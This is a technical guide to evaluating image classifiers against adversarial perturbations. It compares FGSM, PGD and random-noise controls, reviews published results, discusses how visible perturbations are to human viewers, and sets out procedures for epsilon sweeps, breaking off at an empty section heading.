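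Real gradients have entries of different sizes, which narrows the gap between FGSM and random noise. FGSM raises the linearised loss by epsilon times the L1 norm of the gradient, while random signs change it by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of epsilon times the L2 norm. The ratio of the two norms reaches its maximum, √n, only if all n entries have the same magnitude. If the entries follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio is about 0.8 × √n, or 22 for an MNIST digit. If only 100 pixels influence the loss, all equally, the ratio is 10. The maximum is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

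### Results for linear and curved boundaries

Fawzi and his co-authors proved more general versions of this result for the L2 norm. They let epsilon vary and compared the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label with the amount of random noise needed to change it. The size of the smallest perturbation is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another.

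The 2015 paper covers linear classifiers with two classes. Its measure of resistance to noise is the largest L2 norm at which a random perturbation changes the label with a probability of at most t. Averaged over the images, and for any t below 1/12, this satisfies:

√d / √(2 ln(2/t)) ≤ noise norm / smallest perturbation ≤ √d / √(1 − 12t)

Here d is the number of pixel values. The result holds for any linear classifier, however it was trained. With t = 1%, the ratio is between 0.31 × √d and 1.07 × √d, or about 9 to 30 for MNIST.

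A bell-curve calculation narrows this range. One percent of noise draws cross a flat boundary when it lies 2.33 standard deviations away, so the ratio should be close to √d / 2.33, which is 12.0 for MNIST and 23.8 for CIFAR-10. Fawzi and colleagues tested linear support vector machines, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, using 500 noise draws per image. For 4s and 5s in MNIST, the smallest perturbation had an average L2 norm of 0.08 and the noise norm was 0.97, a ratio of about 12. For aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10, the norms were 0.04 and 0.94, a ratio of about 24. The images had an L2 norm of 1, so these classifiers kept their labels in 99% of draws even when the noise was almost as large as the image. Support vector machines with curved, polynomial boundaries had similar ratios.

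*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the analysis to many classes and curved boundaries. It also covered "semi-random" perturbations, where the attacker looks for the smallest combination of m random directions that changes the label. With m = 1 this is a search along a single random line, and with m = d, the input dimension, it is an unrestricted attack. For a flat boundary, the semi-random perturbation needs to be about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest unrestricted one.

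The theorem is much more precise for large m than for a single direction. When its error parameter is 0.05 and there are 250 or more directions, the constants that multiply d/m under the square root lie between 0.8 and 1.3. For a single direction with the same error parameter, the ratio lies between 0.31 × √d and 33 × √d with a probability of at least 70% for two classes. This range is wide because a random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it very far away.

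For curved boundaries, a similar result holds if the boundary is nearly flat. The paper measures flatness by the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it, at the point where the boundary bends most sharply. Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of that ball. The theorem requires:

curvature × distance to the boundary ≤ (0.2 / ζ) × (m / d)

ζ is a constant that is close to 1 when m is large and much greater when m = 1. Even if ζ were 1, the radius for an MNIST digit and a single random direction would have to be at least 3,920 times the distance to the boundary. The condition is strict because noise has to travel much further than an attack before it changes the label, so the boundary has to stay flat over a longer distance. It applies separately to each pair of nearby classes, which allows sharp corners where several boundaries meet.

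The curvature of a real network is hard to calculate, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices instead. The boundaries looked almost flat except at those corners. They also tested the √(d/m) rule on 1,000 images for each of four networks, covering MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On average, the perturbations were between 1.00 and 1.10 times as large as predicted. This strongly supports the rule for semi-random perturbations. The smallest value of m tested was one direction per 100 pixel values, so the evidence for pure noise on deep networks is less direct.

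### Noise and FGSM on the same networks

*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) compared the two attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers with two common network designs, a 62-layer ResNet and a 16-layer VGG. The noise was uniform and used whole brightness levels. At 8/255, it lowered the ResNet's accuracy from 92.0% on clean images to 87.3%. The next table gives the rounded results for both attacks at all three values of epsilon.

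| Network | Epsilon | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under uniform noise | Accuracy under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 2/255 | 92% | 92% | 33% |
| ResNet | 8/255 | 92% | 87% | 15% |
| ResNet | 16/255 | 92% | 76% | 11% |
| VGG | 2/255 | 89% | 89% | 60% |
| VGG | 8/255 | 89% | 88% | 46% |
| VGG | 16/255 | 89% | 80% | 30% |

On the ResNet at 8/255, noise lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points, and FGSM lowered it by 72 points more than noise did. Even at 2/255, FGSM did far more damage than noise at 16/255. The gap was smaller on the VGG, mainly because FGSM did less damage there, so an evaluator can't assume that a result from one network holds for another.

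These figures slightly exaggerate the effect of direction, because uniform noise is smaller than FGSM in L2 norm. The root-mean-square change for uniform noise is 4.9 brightness levels at 8/255 and 9.5 at 16/255, compared with 8 for FGSM at 8/255. If accuracy depends mainly on the L2 norm, random-sign noise at 8/255 would leave the ResNet between 76% and 87% accurate. Size alone would then lower accuracy by 5 to 16 points, and direction would lower it by at least 61 more.

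The gap between FGSM and noise is also hard to interpret at large epsilons. FGSM at 16/255 lowers the ResNet's accuracy to 11%, which is close to random guessing. Accuracy under noise can keep falling as epsilon grows, so the gap shrinks even though the gradient is no less useful. On a ResNet trained on FGSM images, accuracy at 16/255 was lower under noise (84%) than under FGSM (91%), which suggests that the FGSM result is misleading.

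The networks date from 2017, and published comparisons of FGSM with random noise on current models are hard to find. The main MNIST results of Hummel and colleagues, from October 2026, compare FGSM with PGD. At an epsilon of 0.02, accuracy under PGD was 97.58%, nearly the same as under FGSM and about one point below clean accuracy. That comparison doesn't measure how much of the drop random noise would also have caused. Anyone who needs the gap between FGSM and random noise for a current model should therefore run both attacks on it.

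### Training on noise instead of FGSM images

Noise can also serve as a control in training. If a network becomes resistant to FGSM after training on FGSM images, the cause could be the direction of the perturbations or just exposure to imperfect images. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this in 2014 by training maxout networks on MNIST images with added noise and then attacking them with FGSM.

| Training images | Error rate on FGSM images | Average confidence |
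|---|---|---|
| No perturbed images | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Random signs | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |

Training with noise barely changed the error rate. The paper gives one result for each kind of noise, so the differences of a few points could be due to chance. Adversarial training with FGSM lowered the error rate to 17.9%, although that network was also larger.

They explain this by the same cancellation as in the 784-input example. Zero-mean noise has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, including the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Most noisy images are therefore about as easy to classify as the originals, and some are easier, so few of them would force the network to change its response to FGSM. Training code sometimes adds noise before an FGSM step for a different purpose, which is only to change the attack's starting point.

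### One draw or the worst of many

A control should use one noise draw per image, or average the accuracy over several draws. Hummel and colleagues report that accuracy under PGD, which also starts from a random point, ranged from 32.36% to 32.54% over five random seeds at an epsilon of 0.15. Reporting this range for noise would show whether a small drop in accuracy is larger than the variation between draws.

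Counting an image as a failure if any of many noise draws changes its label turns the control into a weak black-box attack, because the evaluator uses the classifier's outputs to choose the perturbation. The resulting accuracy can be much lower than the average accuracy under noise. If noise changes an image's label in 1% of draws, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 draws will change it.

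Even so, repeated draws are a poor substitute for the gradient. In the 784-input example, the most damaging of a million draws typically shifts the score by about 0.27, compared with 1.568 for FGSM. A single draw has a 1 in 2⁷⁸⁴ chance, or about 1 in 10²³⁶, of matching all the FGSM signs.

Combining random directions is much more effective than trying them one at a time. The most damaging of 100 random draws shifts the score by about 0.14. The best combination of the same 100 directions, scaled to the same L2 norm, shifts it by about 0.56, although some pixels then change by more than epsilon. This is the semi-random case from the 2016 paper. Its square-root rule implies that an attacker with one random direction per 100 pixel values needs a perturbation only ten times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation. A perturbation can therefore look like noise even when most of its effect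 comes from using the classifier's gradient.

### Classifiers that noise does hurt

Resistance to noise depends on the classifier. Song and colleagues built one that fails under noise. They used PixelCNN, a model that estimates how probable an image is, to separate normal images from unusual ones. At their chosen threshold, PixelCNN marked 175 of 10,000 clean test images as unusual, compared with 9,874 of 10,000 images with random noise at 8/255. The new classifier returns the ResNet's label for normal images and a random label for unusual ones. They calculate that its accuracy is about 90.6% on clean images and about 11.0% under noise.

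Nobody would deploy this classifier, but ordinary networks can also be sensitive to noise. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, noise at 25/255 lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 93% to 71%, while FGSM lowered it to 24%. Perturbation size alone therefore explains about a third of the drop under FGSM, so leaving out the control would overstate the gradient's effect.

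### A shared cause for noise errors and adversarial examples

The control is meant to separate the effect of a perturbation's size from the effect of its direction. Ford and colleagues argue that errors under noise and adversarial examples nevertheless have the same cause, a region of wrongly classified images close to the original. Noise occasionally moves the image into that region, and an attack searches for the point in it nearest to the original.

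For a linear classifier, the error rate under Gaussian noise determines exactly how far away that point is:

distance to the nearest error = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and μ is the share of noise draws that cause an error. Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, and for 1% it gives −2.33. With a σ of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is therefore at an L2 distance of about 0.23. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise itself has an L2 norm of about 5.54, more than 20 times as large. If all the gradient entries have the same magnitude, an FGSM perturbation with an epsilon of only about 1/255 would cover the distance of 0.23.

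Because the square-root gap is so large, even rare errors under noise imply that an adversarial example is close by. If noise makes the classifier fail on only 1% of images, that is good evidence that the perturbation's direction matters, but no evidence that the classifier is safe.

Deep networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors in 1% of draws and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted.

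For an individual image, the nearest error can be much closer than the formula predicts from the errors seen in noise. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noise draws at a σ of 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest image with that label would be at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle label.

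The paper also uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for any classifier, not only linear ones. If the error rate under noise is μ, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. Because this bounds distances from noisy images, it doesn't prove that there is an error close to the clean image, and that part of the argument depends on the measurements.

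The formula can help explain why noise training failed in 2014, even though Ford and colleagues found that training on Gaussian noise moderately improved resistance to small attacks. Suppose that noise training lowers a linear MNIST classifier's error rate to 1% at a σ of 0.25. The nearest error is then 0.58 away in L2 norm. FGSM at an epsilon of 0.25, the value used in the main MNIST tests of 2014, moves the image by up to 7.0, about twelve times as far. Noise training can move errors further away and still leave them much closer than the distance FGSM can cover.

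If adversarial errors and errors under noise share a cause, a defence that moves errors further from the input should also improve accuracy under large amounts of noise. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that other researchers had already shown to be ineffective. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. Ford and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy under noise as a quick check, because it needs no gradients and a defence can't pass it by hiding them. But the check can reject a defence that works. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network but was no better under noise, which Ford's group attributes to the network's strongly non-linear behaviour.

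## Judging how visible a perturbation is at each epsilon

Epsilon matches human perception only loosely, so an evaluator needs to know what people see at the chosen value. As the perturbation grows, it crosses three separate thresholds: people first notice a change, then find it objectionable, and then misread the image, for example by taking a 3 for an 8. A photograph can look grainy and even unpleasant long before anyone mistakes what it shows.

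The threshold that matters depends on the purpose of the test. An attacker who has to get a picture past a human inspector must keep epsilon below the value at which people notice the perturbation. For robust accuracy, the value at which people start to misread the picture matters most, because a wrong label is the classifier's mistake only if the picture still shows the original object.

### Signal-to-noise ratio

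The quickest measure needs no viewers. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest possible pixel value with the average squared change, on a logarithmic scale in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 × log10(peak² / mean squared change)

A higher value means a smaller change. On the 0 to 1 scale, the peak is 1. FGSM changes every pixel value by epsilon, so before clamping the mean squared change is epsilon², and the formula becomes:

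PSNR = −20 × log10(epsilon)

The mean squared change of uniform noise is a third as large, which adds 10 × log10(3), or 4.8 dB, at every epsilon.

| Epsilon | FGSM or random signs, unclipped | Uniform noise, unclipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 48.1 dB | 52.9 dB |
| 2/255 | 42.1 dB | 46.9 dB |
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 40.9 dB |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 34.8 dB |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 28.8 dB |
| 32/255 | 18.0 dB | 22.8 dB |

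Each doubling of epsilon lowers the PSNR by 6.0 dB. No attack within the same L-infinity limit can have a lower PSNR than the values for FGSM, because no pixel can change by more than epsilon. A PGD image at 8/255 therefore has a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB.

The PSNR of real images is often slightly higher than the table's values because clamping cancels some of the changes. For the FGSM perturbations of Ismalej and colleagues on MNIST at 8/255, it works out at about 32.4 dB instead of 30.1 dB. Uniform noise has the full 4.8 dB advantage only if it can take fractional values. If it takes only whole brightness levels, as it did for Song and colleagues, the advantage shrinks to 4.3 dB at 8/255 and 1.8 dB at 1/255.

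PSNR is a good check that an attack and its noise control have the same size, but a poor guide to how visible they are. Adding 8 brightness levels to every pixel gives a PSNR of 30.1 dB, and so does randomly adding or subtracting 8 levels at each pixel. The first change makes the picture look slightly brighter, while the second covers it in grain.

### SSIM and LPIPS

Two other scores compare patterns instead of single pixels. Zhou Wang and co-authors introduced the structural similarity index (SSIM) in 2004. The software slides a small window, often 11 × 11 pixels, across both images. At each position it calculates the mean brightness of the two patches (m₁ and m₂), their variances (v₁ and v₂) and their covariance (c), which measures how closely the two patterns rise and fall together:

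SSIM = (2m₁m₂ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / [(m₁² + m₂² + C₁)(v₁ + v₂ + C₂)]

C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the division stable, normally 0.0001 and 0.0009 on the 0 to 1 scale. The final score is the average over all positions, and two identical images score 1.

SSIM separates the two pictures that PSNR could not. Brightening a mid-grey patch by 8 levels gives an SSIM of 0.998. Random signs leave the mean brightness and the covariance about the same but add epsilon² to the variance of the perturbed patch, so the formula reduces to roughly:

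SSIM ≈ (2v₁ + C₂) / (2v₁ + epsilon² + C₂)

At 8/255, the score is 0.48 on a perfectly flat patch, where v₁ is zero, and 0.96 on a textured patch whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.1. The same perturbation therefore lowers the score much more on clear sky than on grass.

The other score, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS), uses a neural network. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) describes the calculation. The software feeds both images to an image classifier and records the output of every layer. At each position in a layer, it rescales the list of values to length 1, so that only their proportions count. It then divides by the square root of the number of positions, which stops large layers from dominating, and joins the results into one list per image. LPIPS is the straight-line distance between the two lists. Identical images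 score 0, and a higher score means a larger difference. The original LPIPS also weights the values to fit human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out.

An LPIPS score depends on the network used to compute it, so it can't be interpreted unless the report names that network. For one set of attacks on CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.13 with AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 0.88 with a ResNet-50 they had trained to resist attacks.

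Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) published scores at fixed values of epsilon in *RAID*, a collection of perturbed images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. They made the images with ten steps of PGD against seven detectors at once, on crops of 256 × 256 pixels. The table shows their average scores beside the SSIM values that the formula above gives for random signs.

| Epsilon | SSIM, flat patch (calculated) | SSIM, textured patch (calculated) | SSIM, PGD images (measured) | LPIPS, PGD images (measured) |
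|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Eddoubi and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as proof that people can't see the perturbation. A low LPIPS supports only the claim that the measured distortion is low. They decline to call even their 8/255 images imperceptible, and they describe the changes at 16/255 and 32/255 as clearly measurable.

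The experiments of Laidlaw and colleagues support this caution, although LPIPS agreed well with human judgement on average. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, the average LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of viewers who saw a difference. Because that correlation compares averages over many images, it is a poor guide to how visible the change is in any single image. When Laidlaw and colleagues gave two of their own attacks the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, viewers reported a difference in 9% of pairs for one attack and 27% for the other, so no single LPIPS value marks the point where a change becomes visible.

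### Noticing a change

People who know what to look for can often spot a perturbation at 8/255, the value that most robustness studies of colour images use. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge photographs of birds, resized to 224 × 224 pixels. Each person first saw examples of a clean image and of images perturbed at 1/255 and 8/255. They then judged ten photographs in five versions each (clean and perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255), seeing the 50 images one at a time.

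Viewers almost always missed the smallest perturbations. They identified most of the images at 4/255 and above, and over 80% of those at 8/255. The perturbations came from attacks on a ResNet50 or a DenseNet121. Redgrave and Czajka do not name the attack when they describe the survey, but elsewhere in the paper they use PGD for training and AutoAttack for testing, so the images probably did not come from plain FGSM.

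These rates are hard to apply to everyday viewing because each viewer saw the same bird five times and could compare the versions from memory, which probably made the larger perturbations easier to spot. Four out of five pictures were perturbed, but the low rates at small epsilons show that viewers did not answer "perturbed" every time, which would have caught every attack.

Laidlaw and colleagues found much lower rates with a stricter test. They showed viewers a photograph for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another photograph for one second, and asked whether the two photographs were the same or different. This tests the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that people can detect. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering all seven attacks.

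For an attack with an L-infinity limit, viewers called the pair different 7% of the time at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs different, so some of the correct answers must have been luck. A standard correction removes these false alarms, on the assumption that people who see nothing guess "different" equally often for both kinds of pair:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

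The corrected rates are about 3%, 7% and 36%. At 8/255, roughly one viewer in three therefore saw a real difference.

The gap between 36% and more than 80% has several possible causes. One second leaves little time to look for grain in a sky, and the blank screen prevents the flicker that would draw the eye to a change. The attacks also differed, because Laidlaw and colleagues computed their perturbations on a classifier they had trained to resist the same attack. Redgrave and Czajka note that earlier research found the gradients of such classifiers follow the object in the picture more closely, so the perturbations may look like a faint change in the object's shading instead of grain spread over the whole picture.

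Neither study tested FGSM, so the best direct evidence is an older and rougher estimate. For *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) looked at a few hundred perturbed ImageNet photographs themselves. They judged that gradient-sign perturbations become visible at about 15 brightness levels (an epsilon of 15/255, or 24.6 dB), and that this value depends heavily on the image and the network.

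This estimate is almost twice the epsilon at which the bird survey had a detection rate of over 80%. The two results are compatible if Luo and colleagues recorded when a perturbation becomes obvious, while the survey recorded when an instructed viewer can find it. Perturbations below 15/255 are therefore not necessarily invisible.

Luo and colleagues also examined perturbations from L-BFGS, the slow optimiser used in the 2013 attack. These became visible at the same average change of about 15 levels per pixel, but the largest single-pixel change was then about 100 levels, because the optimiser concentrates its changes on the object. Epsilon is therefore a reasonable guide to visibility only for attacks that spread the change evenly, such as FGSM.

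### Finding the change objectionable

A viewer can notice a perturbation without finding it annoying. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) asked 36 people to compare 31 pairs of images, with the original always on the left and the perturbed version on the right. Viewers rated a pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference that was not annoying and 3 if the difference was annoying.

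The images came from attacks on networks that locate a person's joints in a photograph. The account of the study does not specify which attack produced them, but its conclusion mentions the iterative gradient sign method, which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does.

The paper gives the average rating at each epsilon. Because only three ratings are possible, the average limits how many viewers could have given each one. For example, if the average is 2.86, at least 86% of the ratings must be 3, even if all the others are 2. The last two columns show the limits calculated this way for every epsilon.

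| Epsilon | Average rating | Share who saw a difference | Share who found it annoying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.14 | 7% to 14% | at most 7% |
| 2/255 | 1.15 | 7.5% to 15% | at most 7.5% |
| 4/255 | 1.44 | 22% to 44% | at most 22% |
| 8/255 | 1.96 | 48% to 96% | at most 48% |
| 16/255 | 2.54 | at least 77% | 54% to 77% |
| 32/255 | 2.86 | at least 93% | 86% to 93% |

At 8/255, about half the viewers or more saw a difference, but fewer than half found it annoying. The share who found it annoying passed half somewhere between 8/255 and 16/255.

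Shah and colleagues also publish probabilities that are inconsistent with their average ratings. They estimate a 36.65% chance that a viewer finds an image at 32/255 annoying, although the average rating at that size implies a chance of at least 86%. The error probably comes from fitting a bell curve to ratings that can only be 1, 2 or 3. It is better to use the averages and ignore the probabilities.

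The study has no result for identical pairs, so some of the 7% to 14% at 1/255 may be false alarms. Viewers also knew which picture to search for faults, because the original was always in the same position.

### Misreading the image

None of these four studies asked people to name what a perturbed picture showed. Shah and colleagues claim in their introduction that the attacks do not interfere with human performance, but their viewers rated differences and did not locate any joints. Under one set of examples, they add that perception suffers only at 16/255 and 32/255. Luo and colleagues observed that a perturbation, once visible, begins to hide parts of the object. These remarks are impressions rather than measurements of how often people gave a wrong answer.

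Arithmetic can help when the image is simple. In an MNIST digit, the strokes are close to 1 and the background is close to 0. At an epsilon of 0.25, the strokes can't fall below roughly 0.75 and the background can't rise above 0.25. The perturbation is plainly visible as grey mottling, with a PSNR of only 12 dB before clamping. But the digit and background still differ by at least half the pixel range, which is why people can still read the digits that Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed.

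A perturbation can narrow the gap in pixel value between an object and its background by up to 2 × epsilon. At an epsilon of 0.5, it can turn every MNIST digit into the same uniform grey. No person could read such an image, so a wrong label should not count as a classifier's mistake. Evaluators should keep epsilon well below 0.5 on MNIST.

Photographs often have much less contrast. If a grey bird is 16 levels darker than the sky behind it, a perturbation at 8/255 can in principle erase the outline by lightening the bird and darkening the sky. FGSM rarely does this, because its signs vary from pixel to pixel and the eye averages them over a large area. Thin details such as a bird's leg or a distant road sign are easier to erase, because the eye has fewer pixels to average. These details also distinguish similar classes, such as two species of bird, so people may misread such images at a smaller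 epsilon than pictures of aeroplanes and cars.

### Why the same epsilon looks different

Visibility can vary a lot at a single epsilon. In the images of Eddoubi and colleagues, the LPIPS score at 8/255 averaged 0.09, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Some of the variation in visibility comes from the pictures, and some from the screen and the viewing method.

The grain a perturbation adds is easy to see on a clear sky, a painted wall or out-of-focus skin, because little else there varies from pixel to pixel. In grass, fur or gravel, the existing detail hides it. FGSM changes smooth and textured areas by the same amount.

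Raising a pixel's value by 8 levels increases its light by a larger proportion when the pixel is darker. On a screen that follows the common sRGB standard, a dark pixel at level 30 emits about 49% more light, a mid-grey one at level 128 about 14% more, and a nearly white one at level 240 about 8% more. Shadows can therefore look especially noisy in a dim room, but in a bright room, reflections on the screen easily hide this noise.

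When a high screen resolution or a long viewing distance makes pixels too small to see individually, the eye blends neighbouring ones. If it blends blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, random changes of ±8 levels partly cancel and leave a typical change of 2 levels. Showing a CIFAR-10 image at eight times its width and height makes the perturbation easier to see, because each pixel becomes a block of 8 × 8 screen pixels. An FGSM perturbation may cancel less than random signs do, because neighbouring pixels often have input gradients with the same sign.

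A screen's brightness and contrast settings change how strongly the perturbation stands out, and some cheap screens can't show every brightness level. Browsers and image viewers often smooth a picture when they resize it, which removes part of the perturbation, so the viewer is no longer judging the image that the classifier received.

A person who sees only the perturbed image may mistake its grain for camera noise or compression. With the original beside it, they can see that the grain was added. Switching between the two images in the same position, with no blank screen in between, makes the changed pixels flicker and is usually the most sensitive method. A claim such as "invisible at 4/255" should therefore include the viewing method.

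### A small viewing test

An evaluator can use 16 viewers and 160 images to test a claim that people can't see a perturbation, or that they can still tell what the image shows. Including images with random noise of the same size as the perturbation shows whether viewers react to the amount of change or to the attack's pattern. The plan below covers all three thresholds at epsilons of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255.

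1. Choose 160 test images at random, so that smooth and textured pictures appear in their usual proportions.
2. Make eight altered versions of each image: FGSM at the four epsilons and random signs at the same four. Clamp the results, round them to whole brightness levels and save them as PNG files.
3. Measure the L2 norm of each saved perturbation. If FGSM and noise differ by more than about 5% on an image, replace the image, because clamping has made the comparison unequal.
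4. Divide the images into 16 groups of ten. Each viewer sees eight groups clean and the other eight altered, with one group for each altered version. Shift the groups by one place for each new viewer. Every image then appears once in each altered version and eight times clean, and nobody sees the same picture twice.
5. Use the same screen, brightness, room lighting and viewing distance for everyone. Match each image pixel to one screen pixel, or enlarge by a whole number without smoothing. Show one picture at a time, in random order, for a fixed time such as five seconds.
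6. Before the test, show each viewer a clean picture and two altered ones, one with FGSM and one with noise, taken from images outside the test.
7. For each picture, ask the viewer to pick its class from a list, then to say whether someone has altered it and, if so, whether the alteration is objectionable. The class comes first so that the search for grain doesn't distract from reading the picture.
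8. Calculate the three results separately for each epsilon and for each of FGSM and noise.

Half the pictures are clean, which gives 1,280 answers for estimating the false-alarm rate. If viewers mark 60% of the FGSM images at 8/255 as altered, and 10% of the clean ones, the correction used above gives (0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), a detection rate of about 56%. The misreading rate is the error rate on altered pictures minus the error rate on clean ones, since people also confuse similar classes without any attack.

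Each altered version receives 160 answers. If these were independent, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. But some people answer "altered" far more readily than others, so it is safer to calculate a rate for each viewer and base the margin on how much those 16 rates vary.

Comparing FGSM with noise shows how to interpret a high detection rate. If viewers spot both equally often, they are noticing the amount of change, and a smaller epsilon is the obvious remedy. If they spot FGSM more often, its signs probably form visible streaks or patches. This could easily happen with the logistic regression of Goodfellow and colleagues, where every 3 receives the same pattern and an attentive viewer could learn to recognise it.

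A claim that the change is invisible next to the original needs a second round of testing with pairs, because a test with single pictures cannot support it. Half the pairs are identical, and in the other half the altered picture appears equally often on each side.

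## Measuring accuracy across epsilon values and checking the result

An epsilon sweep measures accuracy on the same images at a series of epsilon values. The results form a curve that starts at clean accuracy and normally falls as the perturbation grows. An evaluator can miss a badly run attack when looking at a single figure, such as robust accuracy at 8/255, but can often detect it from the shape of the whole curve. The evaluator also needs these accuracy figures to weigh against how visible the perturbation is when choosing an epsilon.

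### Running the sweep

1. Choose the test images before running any attack, and use the same ones throughout. The whole test set is best. If PGD is too slow for that, draw a random subset and save the image numbers.
2. Choose the epsilon values. For photographs, 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255 cover the useful range. For MNIST, steps of 0.05 from 0 to 0.3 work well. Add 0.5 and 1 on the 0 to 1 scale as a test of the attack itself.
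3. At every value, run random-sign noise, FGSM and PGD with the same weights, evaluation mode and clamp.
4. Make the PGD step proportional to epsilon. Ten steps of epsilon/4 let each pixel value move by up to 2.5 × epsilon, which is enough to cross the allowed range of 2 × epsilon from any starting point.
5. For each image, attack and epsilon, save the predicted label, the loss and the largest pixel change.
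6. Repeat PGD with twice as many steps at a few values of epsilon. If accuracy drops noticeably, the shorter run stopped too early.
7. Report counts as well as percentages, with a margin of error, and list the PGD step size, number of steps, starting point and random seed.

Inkawhich advises keeping zero in the list of epsilon values because it gives the accuracy on the original images. All three attacks must produce the same number of correct predictions at epsilon zero.

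### Margins of error

A test set is a sample, and another sample of the same size would give a slightly different accuracy. If a share p of n images survives the attack, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 60% accuracy, the margin is about 1 percentage point with 10,000 images and 3 points with 1,000. Kurakin and colleagues calculated their intervals this way from 50,000 ImageNet images, which gives a margin of about 0.4 points at 40% accuracy. The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If none of 1,000 images is classified correctly, the true accuracy could still be as high as about 0.3%.

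The random start of PGD usually adds much less variation than the sampling of test images. Hummel and colleagues tried five seeds at an epsilon of 0.15, and the standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.07 percentage points. The standard error from sampling 10,000 images is 0.47 points at the accuracy they measured, almost seven times as large. Neither number includes the variation between networks trained from different random weights, which an evaluator can measure only by training several networks.

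### A sweep on MNIST

Hummel and colleagues swept FGSM and PGD over seven values of epsilon on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Their percentages convert to these counts:

| Epsilon | In brightness levels | Correct under FGSM | Correct under PGD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9,863 | 9,863 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 5.1 | 9,767 | 9,758 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 9,503 | 9,390 | 113 |
| 0.10 | 25.5 | 8,462 | 7,514 | 948 |
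| 0.15 | 38.3 | 6,020 | 3,247 | 2,773 |
| 0.20 | 51.0 | 2,789 | 602 | 2,187 |
| 0.30 | 76.5 | 172 | 41 | 131 |

Accuracy falls with each increase in epsilon under both attacks, and PGD is always at least as strong as FGSM. The difference between them is largest at intermediate values. At 0.02, the gradient hardly changes over such a short distance, so recomputing it barely strengthens the attack. At 0.30, both attacks fool the classifier on nearly every image, so PGD has little room to improve on FGSM.

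The epsilon at which accuracy falls to 50% summarises a curve in one number. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives about 0.166 for FGSM and 0.129 for PGD. An evaluator who used only FGSM would therefore overstate the perturbation this network can withstand by more than a quarter.

Judging whether the nine-image difference at 0.02 is real requires comparing the attacks image by image. If PGD broke nine images that FGSM didn't, and FGSM broke none that PGD missed, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If PGD broke 30 that FGSM missed and FGSM broke 21 that PGD missed, the difference is still nine but could easily be chance. Saving the result for every image makes this comparison possible.

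The PGD settings weaken the attack at larger epsilons. Hummel and colleagues used 20 steps of 0.01, so a pixel value can move at most 0.20 from its random starting point. At an epsilon of 0.30, a pixel value that starts 0.30 below the original can rise only to 0.10 below it, and only about a third of pixel values start close enough to reach the limit they are moving towards. PGD still did better than FGSM, but longer steps would probably have left fewer than 602 images correctly classified at an epsilon of 0.20.

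Inkawhich's tutorial shows how much a curve depends on the particular weights. Like the network Hummel and colleagues measured, its network has two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 128 units, and the two clean accuracies are within 0.1 points of each other. Under FGSM at an epsilon of 0.15, the tutorial's network labels 7,793 images correctly, compared with 6,020 for the other network. Its accuracy falls to 50% at an epsilon of about 0.21, compared with 0.166 for the other.

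### A ResNet-50 and a vision transformer

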